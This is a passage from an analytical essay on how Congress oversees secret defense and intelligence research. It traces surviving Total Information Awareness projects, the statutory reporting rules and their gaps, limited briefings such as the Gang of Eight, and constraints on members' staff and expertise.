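Section 8131 also allowed agencies to deploy the surviving tools only for lawful military operations outside the United States, or for lawful foreign intelligence conducted "wholly overseas, or wholly against non-United States citizens". These limits applied only to deployment and implementation, so research and testing could continue without them. They also protected fewer people than Wyden's amendment had. Section 8131 alone would not have stopped agencies from using the tools on a permanent resident living in Ohio, who is a US person but not a citizen. Nor would it have stopped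 them from using the tools on an American abroad, as long as the activity took place wholly overseas. In both cases, the activity still had to be lawful under other laws.

Even the length of the ban was unclear. Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003) described the program's end as permanent, while IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA* said Congress had cut off funding through 2004. Spending laws normally last one year, and a ban in one can expire with it unless the wording clearly extends the ban.

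### The new sponsor

The surviving work went to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), an office inside the NSA's headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland. The CIA director had founded it in 1998 to fund speculative computer research for all the intelligence agencies. It had eight technologists and a secret budget, and the government's official directory did not list it, according to the Associated Press report *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies* (Sniffen, 2004).

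In emails obtained by National Journal, Sharkey told Hicks's subcontractors that Congress's decision had left everyone uncertain about their work, but that "a new sponsor has come forward" who would let them continue much of it. The magazine's sources identified the sponsor as ARDA. The project would now be called "Basketball". Another employee reminded the staff that Total Information Awareness "has been terminated and should be referenced in that fashion". Congressional officials, by contrast, refused to tell Sniffen which projects had survived.

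The emails are unpublished and the sources anonymous, but National Journal found support for their account in a public Pentagon list of cooperative and other transaction agreements. The list showed that Basketball had funding until at least September 2004. Testing took place at a center that ARDA ran jointly with Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), the defense contractor that owned Hicks. The list also described the project as a "closed-loop, end-to-end prototype system" that would warn of threats and help officials decide what to do. The 2002 contract documents had used the same words for the Hicks prototype.

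Genoa II became "Topsail", and outsiders can check much of the connection. In 2002 the Air Force laboratory said that Genoa II would make antiterrorist teams faster, smarter and better coordinated. Three years later the same laboratory was running Topsail, which aimed to make teams "faster, smarter and more 'joint'", according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *SAIC to help Air Force improve technology for intelligence analysis* (2005). The article reported a three-year Topsail contract for SAIC, which the laboratory had awarded on September 23, 2005, for $3,744,744, according to FBO Daily's *Next Generation Collaborative Infrastructure* (2005). SAIC was not among the six companies that had won the Genoa II contracts in 2002. Whereas the same firm continued its own work under Basketball, Topsail kept Genoa II's purpose and laboratory but moved at least some of the work to a different company.

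The overlap between research teams is weaker evidence that ARDA took over Poindexter's projects. ARDA already had its own data-mining program, Novel Intelligence from Massive Data, and had awarded $64 million in contracts for it in September 2002. Sniffen reported that at least six of the companies and university researchers involved had also worked for Poindexter. But ARDA chose them a year before the ban, and the overlap may only mean that few people could do this kind of work. Better evidence comes from people with direct knowledge of the contracts, who told Sniffen that some of Poindexter's 18 projects on extracting and linking evidence had survived.

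The president of Cycorp, which had held one of the larger Genoa II contracts, told Sniffen that the closure had left a seven-figure shortfall in the company's budget. The transfer to a new sponsor evidently did not replace all the lost money, at least not immediately.

As of February 2006, National Journal could not establish whether anyone was still working on Basketball. A spokesman for the Air Force laboratory said that Topsail was "in the process of being canceled due to lack of funds", five months after SAIC had won its three-year contract. ARDA was about to move from the NSA to the office of the new Director of National Intelligence and be renamed the Disruptive Technology Office. Anyone following the work would have to know the new names of the projects and their sponsor.

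It is also uncertain whether the NSA used any of the tools in its warrantless eavesdropping on Americans, which had become public a few months earlier. Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote in 2003 that a secret briefing on the eavesdropping program reminded him of Poindexter's work, but that resemblance does not show that the two programs shared software. Robert Popp, Poindexter's deputy, said the NSA had not used the tools for domestic eavesdropping as part of his research. When National Journal asked whether the agency might have done so separately, he said he could not speak to that.

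### Wyden's question

On February 2, 2006, the heads of the main intelligence agencies appeared before the Senate Intelligence Committee. Wyden, a committee member, asked whether several of Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence agencies when the program closed. John Negroponte, the Director of National Intelligence, said he did not know, and Robert Mueller, the FBI director, said he had no knowledge of it. General Michael Hayden, Negroponte's deputy, asked to answer in closed session, according to the transcript in Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency*. Wyden said he would ask again there.

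Hayden had led the NSA until the previous year, so he was the witness most likely to know what an office in its headquarters had been doing. Shane Harris, who wrote the National Journal article, presumed that Hayden's private answer was yes. That is plausible, but a "no" could also have involved secrets. Negroponte's answer is more worrying in some ways, because his office was taking control of ARDA that same year and he either did not know where its projects had come from or would not say in public.

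### Who knew

The executive branch and its contractors may seem to have gotten around Congress. The White House had opposed the ban. The projects then reappeared under new names, often under the same contracts, and their identities were classified. Hicks told its staff to say the old program was over. Two and a half years later, a senator who had led the campaign to close the program was still asking where its parts had gone.

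But the exception was in the law that Congress passed, so neither contractors nor an agency could have arranged it alone. Inouye told the Senate about it on September 25, before the final vote. According to the Congressional Record (2003), he said that the negotiators' review had uncovered "some classified elements" related to the program and that they had agreed to let this effort continue. He had supported a total ban in July. His account suggests that the appropriators learned about the classified work during the summer and changed their minds.

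A second explanation is that a few legislators approved the transfer and the rest did not know. The procedure made the transfer easy to miss. Inouye said the negotiators had finished the $368.7 billion bill in two hours. The House passed it by 407 votes to 15 the day before he spoke. Senator John McCain complained that the House had spent seven minutes on it, and that its appropriations staff were letting only one aide at a time read the text and allowing no copies.

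Still, some of this was known at the time. On September 24 a press release from Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Congress to Eliminate "Total Information Awareness"* (2003), noted that intelligence agencies could still use tools from the program for foreign intelligence. The next day Wyden told Government Executive that the program was "no more" and that "the lights are out". The two statements are consistent if he expected the agencies to use some finished software but not to keep building the system. On September 26, *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On* (2003), in the government secrecy newsletter Secrecy News, pointed out that comparable research would continue. Sniffen's article about the transfers appeared five months later.

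The documents therefore fit the second explanation better, though it needs a correction. A small group approved the exception, but any member who read the public text or listened to Inouye could have known that some of the work would survive. Most members could not have known which projects would continue, under what names, or with which companies. Wyden asked about those details in 2006.

A narrower version of the first explanation is also possible, in which officials put more into the exception than the negotiators expected. Genoa II fits the public phrase "collaboration tools" well. Basketball fits it less well, since a complete early-warning system is more than a set of tools and looks much like what Congress had voted to end. Only the annex could show whether Congress had authorized both projects. If Congress had not, spending fiscal 2004 money on them broke a law that expressly banned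 successors and components. The new names could have been meant to protect classified work from foreign governments rather than to mislead Congress, but they made it much harder for a member who had not seen the annex to check the projects against the law.

The transfer also separated the research from the people who had begun to oversee it. DARPA's program had an internal oversight board, an outside advisory committee and a law that required a detailed report. In December 2003 the Department of Defense Inspector General recommended a formal study of the effects on privacy before anyone continued such research. The Pentagon's research director agreed, but the law did not require these studies for intelligence systems, and by Harris's account the new sponsor had already taken over. The Hicks prototype had included technology to protect privacy, but National Journal reported that ARDA may have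 cut it back or dropped it.

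## What Congress must be told, and the exceptions

Federal law requires the executive branch to tell Congress about secret programs, but who in Congress is told depends on who runs a program and what officials call it. Poindexter's projects changed in both respects.

### Defense programs

Congress wrote the main rule for the Pentagon in December 1987, after several years of complaints that officials were withholding information about a growing number of secret programs. The rule is section 119 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the part of the collected federal statutes that governs the military. By March 1 each year, the Secretary of Defense is to report the total requested for special access programs and, for each one:

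- a brief description;
- a brief discussion of its major milestones;
- its actual cost in every year so far;
- its estimated total cost, with estimates for the current year, the coming budget year and the four years after that.

Another report, due by February 1, covers new programs. It must justify each program's special access status, estimate its total cost and identify existing programs or technologies that resemble it. The last item could expose duplicated work if the person writing the report has access to the existing program.

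The reports go to the Armed Services and Appropriations Committees of each house and to the defense subcommittees of Appropriations. The Pentagon may not start a special access program until 30 days after notifying these panels. Members can object during that time, but the program does not need their approval.

The Secretary can leave information out of the reports after deciding, case by case, that including it would harm national security. The Secretary must then give that information, and the reason for withholding it, to the chair and senior minority member of each of the six panels. That is at most twelve people, and fewer if someone leads both a committee and its subcommittee. A program handled this way is called a waived program. The waiver power does not mention the 30-day notice, so on a plain reading the full committees must still be told that a waived program is about to begin,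 but section 119 does not specify what the notice must contain.

A note in the same title of the U.S. Code as section 119 lists both of the section's annual reports among those "no longer" required after December 31, 2021, although the section's text still calls for them. The August 2025 edition of section 119 refers readers to the note. The list covers dozens of other Pentagon reports, including one on overseas voting, so Congress was probably cutting paperwork rather than making a decision about secrecy. It may not have noticed the effect on the section 119 reports, because a law it passed in March 2022 still describes the Pentagon as "required to submit reports on special access programs under section 119", a phrase that also appears in an older statute.

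The Pentagon may well have kept sending the reports, since the committees that receive them write its budget. But as the law stood in that edition, section 119 clearly required only the 30-day notice and reports on changes in a program's classification or in the policy for creating such programs. The list of canceled reports does not include the report on "alternative compensatory control measures", which are extra restrictions the Pentagon puts on secret work without creating a special access program. The Pentagon therefore appears to be required to give Congress a fuller yearly account of work under these measures than of special access programs, which are more tightly guarded.

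### Intelligence programs

The intelligence agencies have a broader duty. They must keep the House and Senate Intelligence Committees "fully and currently informed" of all intelligence activities except covert actions, which have their own rule. The duty includes work that others carry out "for or on behalf of" an agency, so it covers contractors' work. The agencies must also supply any information in their "custody or control" that either committee requests for its work. Both duties are subject to "due regard" for protecting sources, methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters".

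The words "custody or control" matter when a company has kept research. An agency that has the company's final report must normally produce it on request. It is less clear whether the agency must produce test data that only the company has. If the contract entitles the agency to demand the data, a committee can argue that the agency controls it. Otherwise, the committee may have to seek the data from the company.

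A more detailed rule, the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs*, has covered the agencies' controlled access programs since March 2022. The Director of National Intelligence must brief the intelligence committees, the Appropriations Committees and the four party leaders on every such program at least twice a year. An agency must notify the same people before it creates a program or a compartment, which is a restricted subdivision of a program. There is no 30-day wait, so the notice can arrive the day before work begins. Each agency must also send a yearly list of its active and closed compartments. According to the Congressional Research Service, the act that created this rule ordered a one-time report on when and why each program began, its yearly cost and how agencies were using it. This suggests that the committees did not already have a full inventory.

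In December 2024 Congress added two limits. An agency may not spend National Intelligence Program money on a new controlled access program or compartment until it has notified Congress. It must also notify Congress before it moves a "capability" out of a controlled access program, whether to another one, a Pentagon special access program or anywhere else. The agency can skip this second notice if it needs to deal with an urgent counterintelligence problem or maintain access during a reorganization.

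The transfer rule applies when something leaves a controlled access program, so it would have done little to help Congress follow Total Information Awareness, whose work moved from the Pentagon into an intelligence agency. An agency that takes in an outside project would have to give notice of any new program or compartment, but it would not have to say where the work came from.

An earlier draft of the law, in the House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022* (2021), would have required the Pentagon to send the intelligence committees its section 119 reports on any special access program related to intelligence. The final law covers only programs under the intelligence agencies' own directive. For a Pentagon program with an intelligence purpose, the intelligence committees must still rely on the general duty to keep them informed.

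### The Gang of Eight

A covert action is an operation meant to influence events abroad while hiding the US government's role. The president must normally report a covert action to both intelligence committees before it starts. Since 1980 the president has had the option of telling only the Gang of Eight: the chairs and senior minority members of the intelligence committees, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate.

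According to the Congressional Research Service's 2013 report *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, the president may limit access to notice of a covert action only after deciding that this is essential to meet "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States", and must give the reasons in writing. Within 180 days, the president must give all members of the intelligence committees either access to the original notice or a statement of why the limit is still necessary. If the president gives no advance notice, the law requires a report "in a timely fashion" to the full committees, a larger group than would have received limited advance notice.

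Most research is not covert action, though a company might build a device for use in a covert action. Since 2010, when deciding whether a new step in an operation is significant enough to report to Congress, the president has had to consider whether the operation needs wider authority for research or development.

Secret intelligence research is more likely to reach a smaller group. For sensitive intelligence work other than covert action, officials sometimes brief only the four leaders of the intelligence committees, usually orally. The Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* found no basis in statute for this practice, which committee leaders have generally accepted. Officials defend it by citing the "due regard" clause. The 180-day deadline does not apply to these briefings because it comes from the covert action law.

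### The rest of the government

A 1993 law covers special access programs in departments other than the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the NNSA, which reports on its own programs separately. The law's 30-day wait and the required contents of its reports closely follow section 119, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. The department reports to the party leaders, the committees responsible for its work and budget, and the main government oversight committee in each house. A department head can waive parts of the report but must then give the missing information to the same committees, so they still receive almost everything.

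The weakness of the 1993 law was its definition of a special access program. The definition covered a program only if a department head had created it and the president had formally designated that person to classify information. A program that the president ordered and White House staff ran might not have qualified.

In March 2022 Congress addressed this with the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law*. It extends to "any similar sensitive program established anywhere in the Federal Government", including one the president directs. Only the four party leaders receive the reports, but the rule is stricter than section 119 in other ways, because it has no waiver and the office in charge may not spend money on the program until it has briefed the leaders.

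The law shows that Congress thought a program could escape the earlier rules, but not that one had. The Congressional Research Service noted a month later that special access programs under the National Security Council, the president's security staff, are managed separately from those of the intelligence agencies. Congress may have had such programs in mind, or its staff may have found a gap in the definitions and closed it.

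The new duty does not apply to the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies, despite the words "anywhere in the Federal Government", because they have their own rules. Those rules depend on how a project is labeled. If a Pentagon office restricts a project informally, without making it a special access program or using alternative compensatory control measures, none of these special reporting rules applies, and Congress would have to find the project through the ordinary budget.

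### What the reports can leave out

None of these laws requires a routine report to name the contractor, describe the technical findings or state who owns the results. An official may well name the company in a "brief description", but the description can be complete and lawful without the name. The official can also list a successful flight test as a milestone without explaining what the test revealed.

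The briefings on controlled access programs come closest to covering results, because they must document how a program has achieved outcomes "consistent with requirements". A committee could learn from this that a sensor met its specification. It would not necessarily learn which designs had failed, or whether the government could give the drawings to another firm. The Director of National Intelligence must also name a "control officer" for each program, but this official administers access and is not the person or company doing the research.

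The Pentagon's reporting rules are also weak when a program ends. The original 1987 law required the Secretary to report within 30 days whenever a program's special access status changed. In 1990, Congress replaced this with a duty to report changes in classification. A program can close without any change in the classification of its papers, so the committees may receive no report when the company is asking which papers it can keep.

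Committees can still demand any of these facts, but they are most likely to do so when they already suspect a problem.

### A $40 million project under the rules

To see how the rules combine, suppose the Air Force spends $15 million on the imaginary firm's infrared sensor as an ordinary special access program. The Secretary then waives the normal reporting, and the Air Force spends another $15 million. Next, an intelligence agency takes over the work as a compartment of a controlled access program, spends $10 million and cancels the work. The firm continues it with its own research budget. The table assumes the Pentagon still files the annual reports.

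| Stage | Who must be told | What they must receive |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary special access program, $15 million | The Armed Services and Appropriations Committees of both houses, and the defense subcommittees | Notice 30 days before the start, then a yearly description with milestones and costs |
| Waived program, $15 million | The chair and senior minority member of each of those panels | The information missing from the reports, and the reason for the waiver |
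| Compartment at an intelligence agency, $10 million | Both intelligence committees, both Appropriations Committees and the four party leaders | Notice before the start, briefings on the wider program twice a year, and the compartment's place on a yearly list |
| The firm's own research | Nobody in Congress | Nothing |

When the Secretary waives reporting on a program, rank-and-file members of the defense panels may notice that it is missing from the report after reading about it the year before. They can ask about it, but only the panels' leaders are sure to know the answer.

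Once the project moves to the intelligence agency, the Armed Services Committees no longer have to be told about it. The leaders of the Appropriations Committees are the only people certain to hear about the project both before and after the move, apart from anyone who sits on two of the committees. Even they might not recognize it under a new name. The agency need not mention in its notice the $30 million that the Air Force has already spent, so the intelligence committees could think the sensor costs much less than it does.

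The Armed Services Committees would have one argument for continued access to the project. A provision added in 2021 to *Title 10, §119a* of the U.S. Code forbids the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence to cut off the defense committees' access to classified programs they could see at that time, or to later programs within their jurisdiction. The committees could claim that an Air Force sensor still qualifies, but they would first have to find out where the project had been moved.

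After the agency cancels the work, the compartment appears once on the list of closed compartments. If the agency deliberately hands the technology to the firm, it may also have to give notice that a capability is leaving the program. If the agency just stops paying, the firm keeps what it has, and there is probably no transfer to report. The firm's later research is no longer "for or on behalf of" an agency, even if the government reimburses part of the cost as overhead on other contracts.

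Congress is entitled to even less if the Pentagon stopped filing annual reports when the legal requirement ended. The Secretary then has no report to waive, and the duty to brief the committee leaders ends too. Section 119 would guarantee Congress little more than the first notice for all $30 million the Air Force spent.

### Whether agencies complied

The Pentagon was poorly placed to obey the 1987 law when Congress passed it. GAO's *Special Access Programs*, from April 1988, found that the department could not determine how many such programs it had. The department kept no complete list, citing security reasons.

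GAO's *Special Access Programs* (1989) summarized a classified review of about 30 programs. The number of Pentagon audit and inspection bodies examining such programs had risen from two to eight since 1978. But the Air Force and the Navy were not sending a senior official the yearly reports on security and audits that the department's own regulation required, and they did not routinely tell that official when programs began or ended. These internal reports were separate from the ones due to Congress, but the official could not oversee the programs properly without them. The number of carve-out contracts had grown from 63 in 1971 to 1,061 in 1987.

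GAO wanted the Secretary of Defense to receive a report at least once a year on who was breaking the rules. The Pentagon preferred to report "as needed", but GAO replied that the "prolonged pattern of noncompliance" showed this was not enough. GAO's page on the 1989 report now marks its broader recommendation, that the services should comply with the rules, as implemented. GAO cites a revised Pentagon directive from January 1989, which came out before the review. The label therefore reflects a change in the rules and is weak evidence that the Air Force and the Navy had started to follow them.

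GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (1992) was more favorable. It found that the Pentagon had strengthened its oversight and was giving Congress "adequate information". It also found that special access programs had cost increases, delays and performance problems similar to those in ordinary programs, but that the Pentagon monitored them less well, with weak controls over contracting and technical matters, and poor record-keeping. Congress may therefore have received everything it asked for, but in reports that officials compiled from bad records. The public summary does not explain what GAO counted as adequate.

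In 2013 the Congressional Research Service said it was still unclear whether presidents had limited Gang of Eight notices of covert action to the rare cases Congress intended, or had given the required reasons. It was also unclear whether the eight had ever decided to tell the full committees.

### The argument over narrow notice

The executive branch's practical argument for withholding information from Congress is that it might leak. In 1980 President Carter did not tell the intelligence committees in advance about the attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, because he feared disclosure. One senior Republican on the Senate committee sympathized, saying, "The more people you tell, the more danger there is of losing life." The committee's chairman, Birch Bayh, was furious and suggested that presidents could in future tell a smaller group, so that at least somebody responsible for oversight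 would know. Congress created the Gang of Eight later that year. This was partly a gain for Congress, since the alternative in the hostage case had been to tell no one.

Later officials made a similar case for limiting notice of other intelligence work. Before becoming CIA director, Leon Panetta told the Senate that briefing only the committee leaders could be prudent when disclosure would put lives at risk. James Clapper, then the nominee for Director of National Intelligence, argued that the law required him to inform the committees but gave him some latitude over how to do so.

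There is also a constitutional argument that the president may withhold advance notice altogether, and the covert action law leaves room for it. In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee tried to let the committees, not the president, decide when to limit a briefing. The White House objected and warned that the president's advisers would recommend a veto. Congress settled for the written reasons and the 180-day deadline.

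Supporters add that the few members who are told can take their concerns straight to the president or try to cut off funding. Critics reply that these members "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel" or discuss the matter with their committee colleagues. Silvestre Reyes, a former chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, reportedly said he could not bring lawyers or experts to such briefings under George W. Bush because the administration and the agencies "called the shots".

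Congress bears some of the responsibility. The Congressional Research Service found no statute that restricts how committee leaders share what they learn with the rest of their committee. The sponsors of the 1980 law expected the eight to decide when to inform everyone else, under procedures that the committees would write. The committees' rules do not appear to contain such procedures, and any that exist seem to have come from the executive branch.

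The leak argument is strong for a rescue mission, which lasts a few days and can fail if one person talks. It is weaker for years of research involving engineers, suppliers and accountants. When Congress revised the covert action law in 1991, its negotiators expected presidents to limit knowledge inside the executive branch as tightly as they limited it in Congress. If the Pentagon held waived programs to that standard, it would struggle to justify telling only twelve legislators about a project on which a contractor employed two hundred people. It could answer that most of the two hundred know only their own part, while a legislator would learn the purpose of the whole. That is a fair reason to choose carefully whom to brief, but not to keep the restriction for as long as the research lasts.

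A president who tells only the Gang of Eight about a covert action has to justify that limit again after 180 days. The Secretary of Defense has no such deadline for a waived program. Deciding each year what to leave out of the annual reports used to serve as a substitute, but the Secretary no longer makes that decision if the reports have stopped.

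## Why a briefing may not bring understanding

On July 17, 2003, Vice President Dick Cheney and the heads of the CIA and the NSA met the four leaders of the congressional intelligence committees to discuss a secret program. Under it, the NSA was monitoring, without warrants, the international calls and emails of people in the United States whom it suspected of links to al-Qaeda. Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, wrote to Cheney the same day. He wrote by hand so that his staff would not see anything classified, according to Kalven (2006), in *CNN's Ensor suggested Rockefeller was disingenuous in criticism of administration briefings*.

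Rockefeller wrote to Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and that the security rules stopped him from consulting staff or a lawyer. He therefore felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". Emptywheel's *TIA and TSP Timing* (2007) notes that he kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure rooms. In a passage quoted by the digital rights group EFF, James Risen, one of the New York Times reporters who exposed the program in December 2005, wrote that he had found no evidence that Cheney ever replied.

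Rockefeller released the letter a few days after the newspaper's story. Pat Roberts, the Kansas Republican who chaired the committee, answered that a senator has real tools for influencing the executive and that "Feigning helplessness is not one of those tools." In his statement, which appears in The American Spectator's *Roberts Rakes Rockefeller*, Roberts said Rockefeller could have talked to him or the other members who knew about the program, objected to Cheney at a briefing, or proposed legislation. Roberts remembered no objection, and said Rockefeller had spoken in favor of the program only two weeks earlier. The Washington Times (2005) reported Rockefeller's reply that the real question was whether the administration had informed Congress as the law required, and that it had not.

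The letter counts against part of Roberts's account. Rockefeller began by saying that he was writing to "reiterate" his concerns. That would be an odd thing to tell Cheney, who had been at the meeting, if Rockefeller had said nothing there. Roberts's point about the members who already knew is stronger, since no statute stopped Rockefeller from pressing them. Legislation would have been much harder. In *Reid Statement on Administration Consultation on Secret Surveillance Program* (2005), Harry Reid, then the Senate Democratic leader, thought it likely that 96 of the 100 senators, including 13 of the 15 on the Intelligence Committee, first learned of the program from the newspaper.

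But Roberts's three options were all ways to object, and Rockefeller did not know enough to decide whether he should. He could not tell whether the program was lawful or worked as the briefers described, and none of the options would have let him consult an engineer or a lawyer.

President Bush said leaders in Congress had received more than a dozen briefings on the program, but some of them said they had learned little. Bob Graham, who led the Senate committee when the program began, recalled a session about changes in international surveillance that "seemed fairly mechanical", according to CBS News' *Dems Say They Never OK'd Spy Plan*. Tom Daschle, Reid's predecessor, said officials had forbidden him to take notes or bring staff. "You don't even know what questions to ask," he said. By then these Democrats had reason to play down what they had known. Rockefeller's letter is better evidence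 because he wrote it on the day of the briefing, more than two years before the program became public.

In March 2006 the Senate committee rejected Rockefeller's proposal for a thorough review, as he complained in *Vice Chairman Rockefeller's Reaction to Senate Intelligence Committee Action Today* (2006). In May, five months of publicity led the White House to agree to brief both full committees, which a private letter had failed to achieve in more than two years.

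### Who may help a member

Members of Congress are entitled to classified information by virtue of their office, without a security clearance, but their aides need one. Much of the most sensitive material is sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which concerns intelligence sources and methods. An aide with only a Top Secret clearance cannot read it.

In April 2019, 637 Senate staff had clearances and 284 of them were eligible for SCI, according to *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. Only 37 senators had an aide eligible for SCI, and POGO could find no public count for the House. In November 2021, the Senate began letting every senator nominate one personal aide for SCI clearance, according to First Branch Forecast's *Senate Personal Offices Now Allowed a Staffer With TS/SCI Clearance* (2021). The House has not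 made the same change.

The present limits appear in the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) and in AGI's *FY2027 Legislative Branch Appropriations Proposals* (2026). (AGI here is a group that campaigns for changes in how Congress works.)

| Employer | Aides who may have a clearance | Aides who may have SCI |
|---|---|---|
| House member's own office | Two | None |
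| Senator's own office | Two, or three if the senator sits on certain committees | One |
| Committee | As many positions as the chair thinks need one | Those whose work requires it |

A House member who wants to discuss an SCI document must do so with committee or leadership aides, who don't work for the member. In 2021 this was true even for members of the House Intelligence Committee. By contrast, each member of the Senate Intelligence Committee chooses one cleared aide and can dismiss them.

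Congressional staff can wait a year or more for a clearance, according to AGI, and House aides cannot get a temporary one. Since a House term lasts two years, a new member could be halfway through it before an aide can read anything secret. Even then the aide must have a need to know, and POGO describes an unresolved disagreement over who decides that. Congressional rules say the congressional office decides, while agencies claim the decision belongs to whichever agency produced the information.

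Committees also control what they share with other members. If a House member from outside the House Intelligence Committee asks to see its files, the chair, after consulting the senior minority member, can allow full or partial access, offer only a briefing, or refuse. The committee also decides whether the member may take notes or bring a cleared aide, and it may restrict access at the executive branch's request. By contrast, under the House Armed Services Committee's rules, any House member who asks gets access, though aides still need the right clearance and a need to know.

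Outside experts are even harder to bring in. A university physicist cannot see the documents without access to the program, and most physicists who have access work for the agency or the contractor. A member of Congress who doubts what the program's engineers say may only be able to consult other engineers with a stake in the program.

### Knowing what to ask

Suppose the imaginary firm with the infrared sensor tells a committee that its device detected 19 of 20 drones in a test. Most members will think the test was a success. An engineer would ask how often the sensor reported a drone that was not there, who chose the test site, and how warm the ground was that day. The briefers could have answered all of these questions truthfully, but no member asked them.

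Few members have this kind of training, since most come from law, business or politics. Until 1995 they could turn to the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 to study technical questions for its committees. Its staff included scientists and engineers, and it consulted panels of outside specialists. A new Republican majority ended its funding as part of broader spending cuts. GAO has since set up a science and technology team that does some of the same work.

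Technical staff are of little use on a secret program unless they have access to it. The political scientist Amy Zegart reports in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* that around 2011, about 1,000 Government Accountability Office employees had Top Secret clearances, but only 73 were cleared for sensitive compartmented information. A revived Office of Technology Assessment would face the same obstacle unless Congress also secured access for its staff.

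Members therefore depend heavily on their briefers, who usually come from the program or the agency that runs it. These briefers know the most about the work and have the most to lose if Congress stops it. They can mislead a committee without lying, because they choose which tests to describe and may share the contractor's optimism. "Legislators know only what the executive branch chooses to tell them," Zegart told the political scientist Henry Farrell in 2020.

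She also told him that written reports could not replace in-person briefings, because oversight depends on asking questions and following them up. The number of briefings is a poor measure of oversight. In 2009 the Department of Homeland Security gave Congress more than 2,000 briefings and spent the equivalent of 66 years of one person's work answering questions from Congress. A few well-prepared questions might have served both Congress and the department better.

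### Patrols and alarms

Congress has never tried to check everything itself. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) gave the standard explanation, which distinguishes two methods of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups inspect an agency's decisions, complain and seek a remedy, and then waits for complaints.

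They argued that legislators sensibly prefer alarms. On patrol, legislators spend time on programs that are working well, whereas an alarm directs them to a problem that a voter or an organized group cares about. Apparent neglect may therefore be an efficient division of labor. Later scholars found that Congress also often checks on programs without a complaint, so the preference is weaker than the theory predicts. The distinction is still useful for secret research because it shows how much Congress ordinarily relies on people outside government.

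Outsiders can raise an alarm only if they can see that something is wrong. In an open program, a losing bidder can protest the award, a professor can criticize the design, and a reporter can compare this year's budget with last year's. Secrecy shuts out most of them, and a rival company may not even know that the contract existed. Public complaints about Total Information Awareness died down once its surviving parts had moved into the classified annex. Even when research is public, few people have a strong reason to complain about a failed study, because each taxpayer loses only a little and nobody in particular is harmed.

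Most of the people who could still alert Congress work inside the program. They can leak information or report abuses through official channels, but Deeks (2020), in *Secrecy Surrogates*, describes weaknesses in both. Leaks are sporadic, usually illegal and sometimes harmful to security, and people who use official channels often suffer retaliation even though the law forbids it. Deeks puts more hope in technology companies, U.S. states and foreign allies, which know a lot about some threats and whose help the government needs. They can sometimes challenge officials without revealing secrets.

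That hope is more realistic for a company that the NSA asks for help against hackers than for one that depends on a research contract. The contractor has the expertise to spot a problem in its own project, but it could lose the project by raising an alarm. Congress would therefore need to check on secret research itself more often than on open research, and it has fewer people who can do so.

### What members gain from the work

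Zegart's research suggests that Congress has chosen some of this weakness. She interviewed more than eighty intelligence officials, legislators and staff, and counted the hearings of fifteen committees in five separate years between 1985 and 2005. The intelligence committees held the fewest hearings in four of those years. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, open and closed, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. She acknowledges that hearings are a rough measure, because a phone call from a committee aide can change an agency's plans without being counted.

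She attributes this to how little members gain from the work. Voters seldom think about intelligence, and members cannot tell them what they have done on it. Companies that build secret satellites cannot campaign for them in public as fighter jet makers can for their planes, so even a member with a satellite factory in the district gains less from learning the subject. Michael Hayden, who by then had also led the CIA, said that serving on the committee never wins a member a new bridge or road, and called it "an act of patriotism".

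The House made learning harder by limiting members to four terms on its intelligence committee, a rule still in force when Zegart spoke to Farrell. The Senate kept its own limit until 2005. Graham said that learning the basics took half of an eight-year stint. Between 1975 and 2008, only 5 percent of the House Intelligence Committee's members served ten years or more, compared with 32 percent on the House Armed Services Committee. Two of the 535 members of Congress in 2009 and 2010 had ever worked for an intelligence agency. One aide estimated that fewer than half of the committee members came to the secure rooms to read the documents.

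Members who understand a program may still be unable to stop its funding. Members of the Senate Intelligence Committee understood one secret satellite program well enough to call it wasteful, and the committee voted twice, with support from both parties, to end it. The program's cost had reportedly grown from $5 billion to $9.5 billion. The Appropriations Committees, which controlled the funds, overruled the Intelligence Committee. In 2004 Rockefeller took the unusual step of objecting to the program on the Senate floor, without naming it.

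The appropriators had little time for details. In fiscal 2010 the Senate's defense subcommittee had seven professional staff for a budget of $636 billion, or about $91 billion per staff member. Kit Bond, the Intelligence Committee's vice chairman, said the subcommittee usually settled the whole intelligence bill in about twenty minutes. Several former committee members said agencies knew this and took their requests to the appropriators when the intelligence committees refused them.

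Zegart's evidence is mainly about intelligence agencies. The Armed Services Committees, which oversee secret weapons programs, have more staff and more experienced members, often a third or more of whom have served in the military. Even so, in 1990 they heard a confident account of a secret aircraft that was already in serious trouble.

### The A-12

The A-12 was to be a stealth attack aircraft that could fly from carriers. In January 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop it, at a target price of $4.4 billion and a ceiling of $4.8 billion, GAO told Congress. The companies were supposed to pay any costs above the ceiling.

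In December 1989 Cheney, then Secretary of Defense, ordered a review of four aircraft programs, including the A-12. On April 26, 1990, he reported the results to Congress, saying that the A-12 would fly by early 1991 and that the companies would finish development within the ceiling. On June 1, 36 days later, the companies told the Navy that the first flight would be significantly late, that the overrun was more than they could absorb, and that the aircraft would not meet some of its specifications. GAO's *Navy's A-12 Avenger* gives the dates of both statements.

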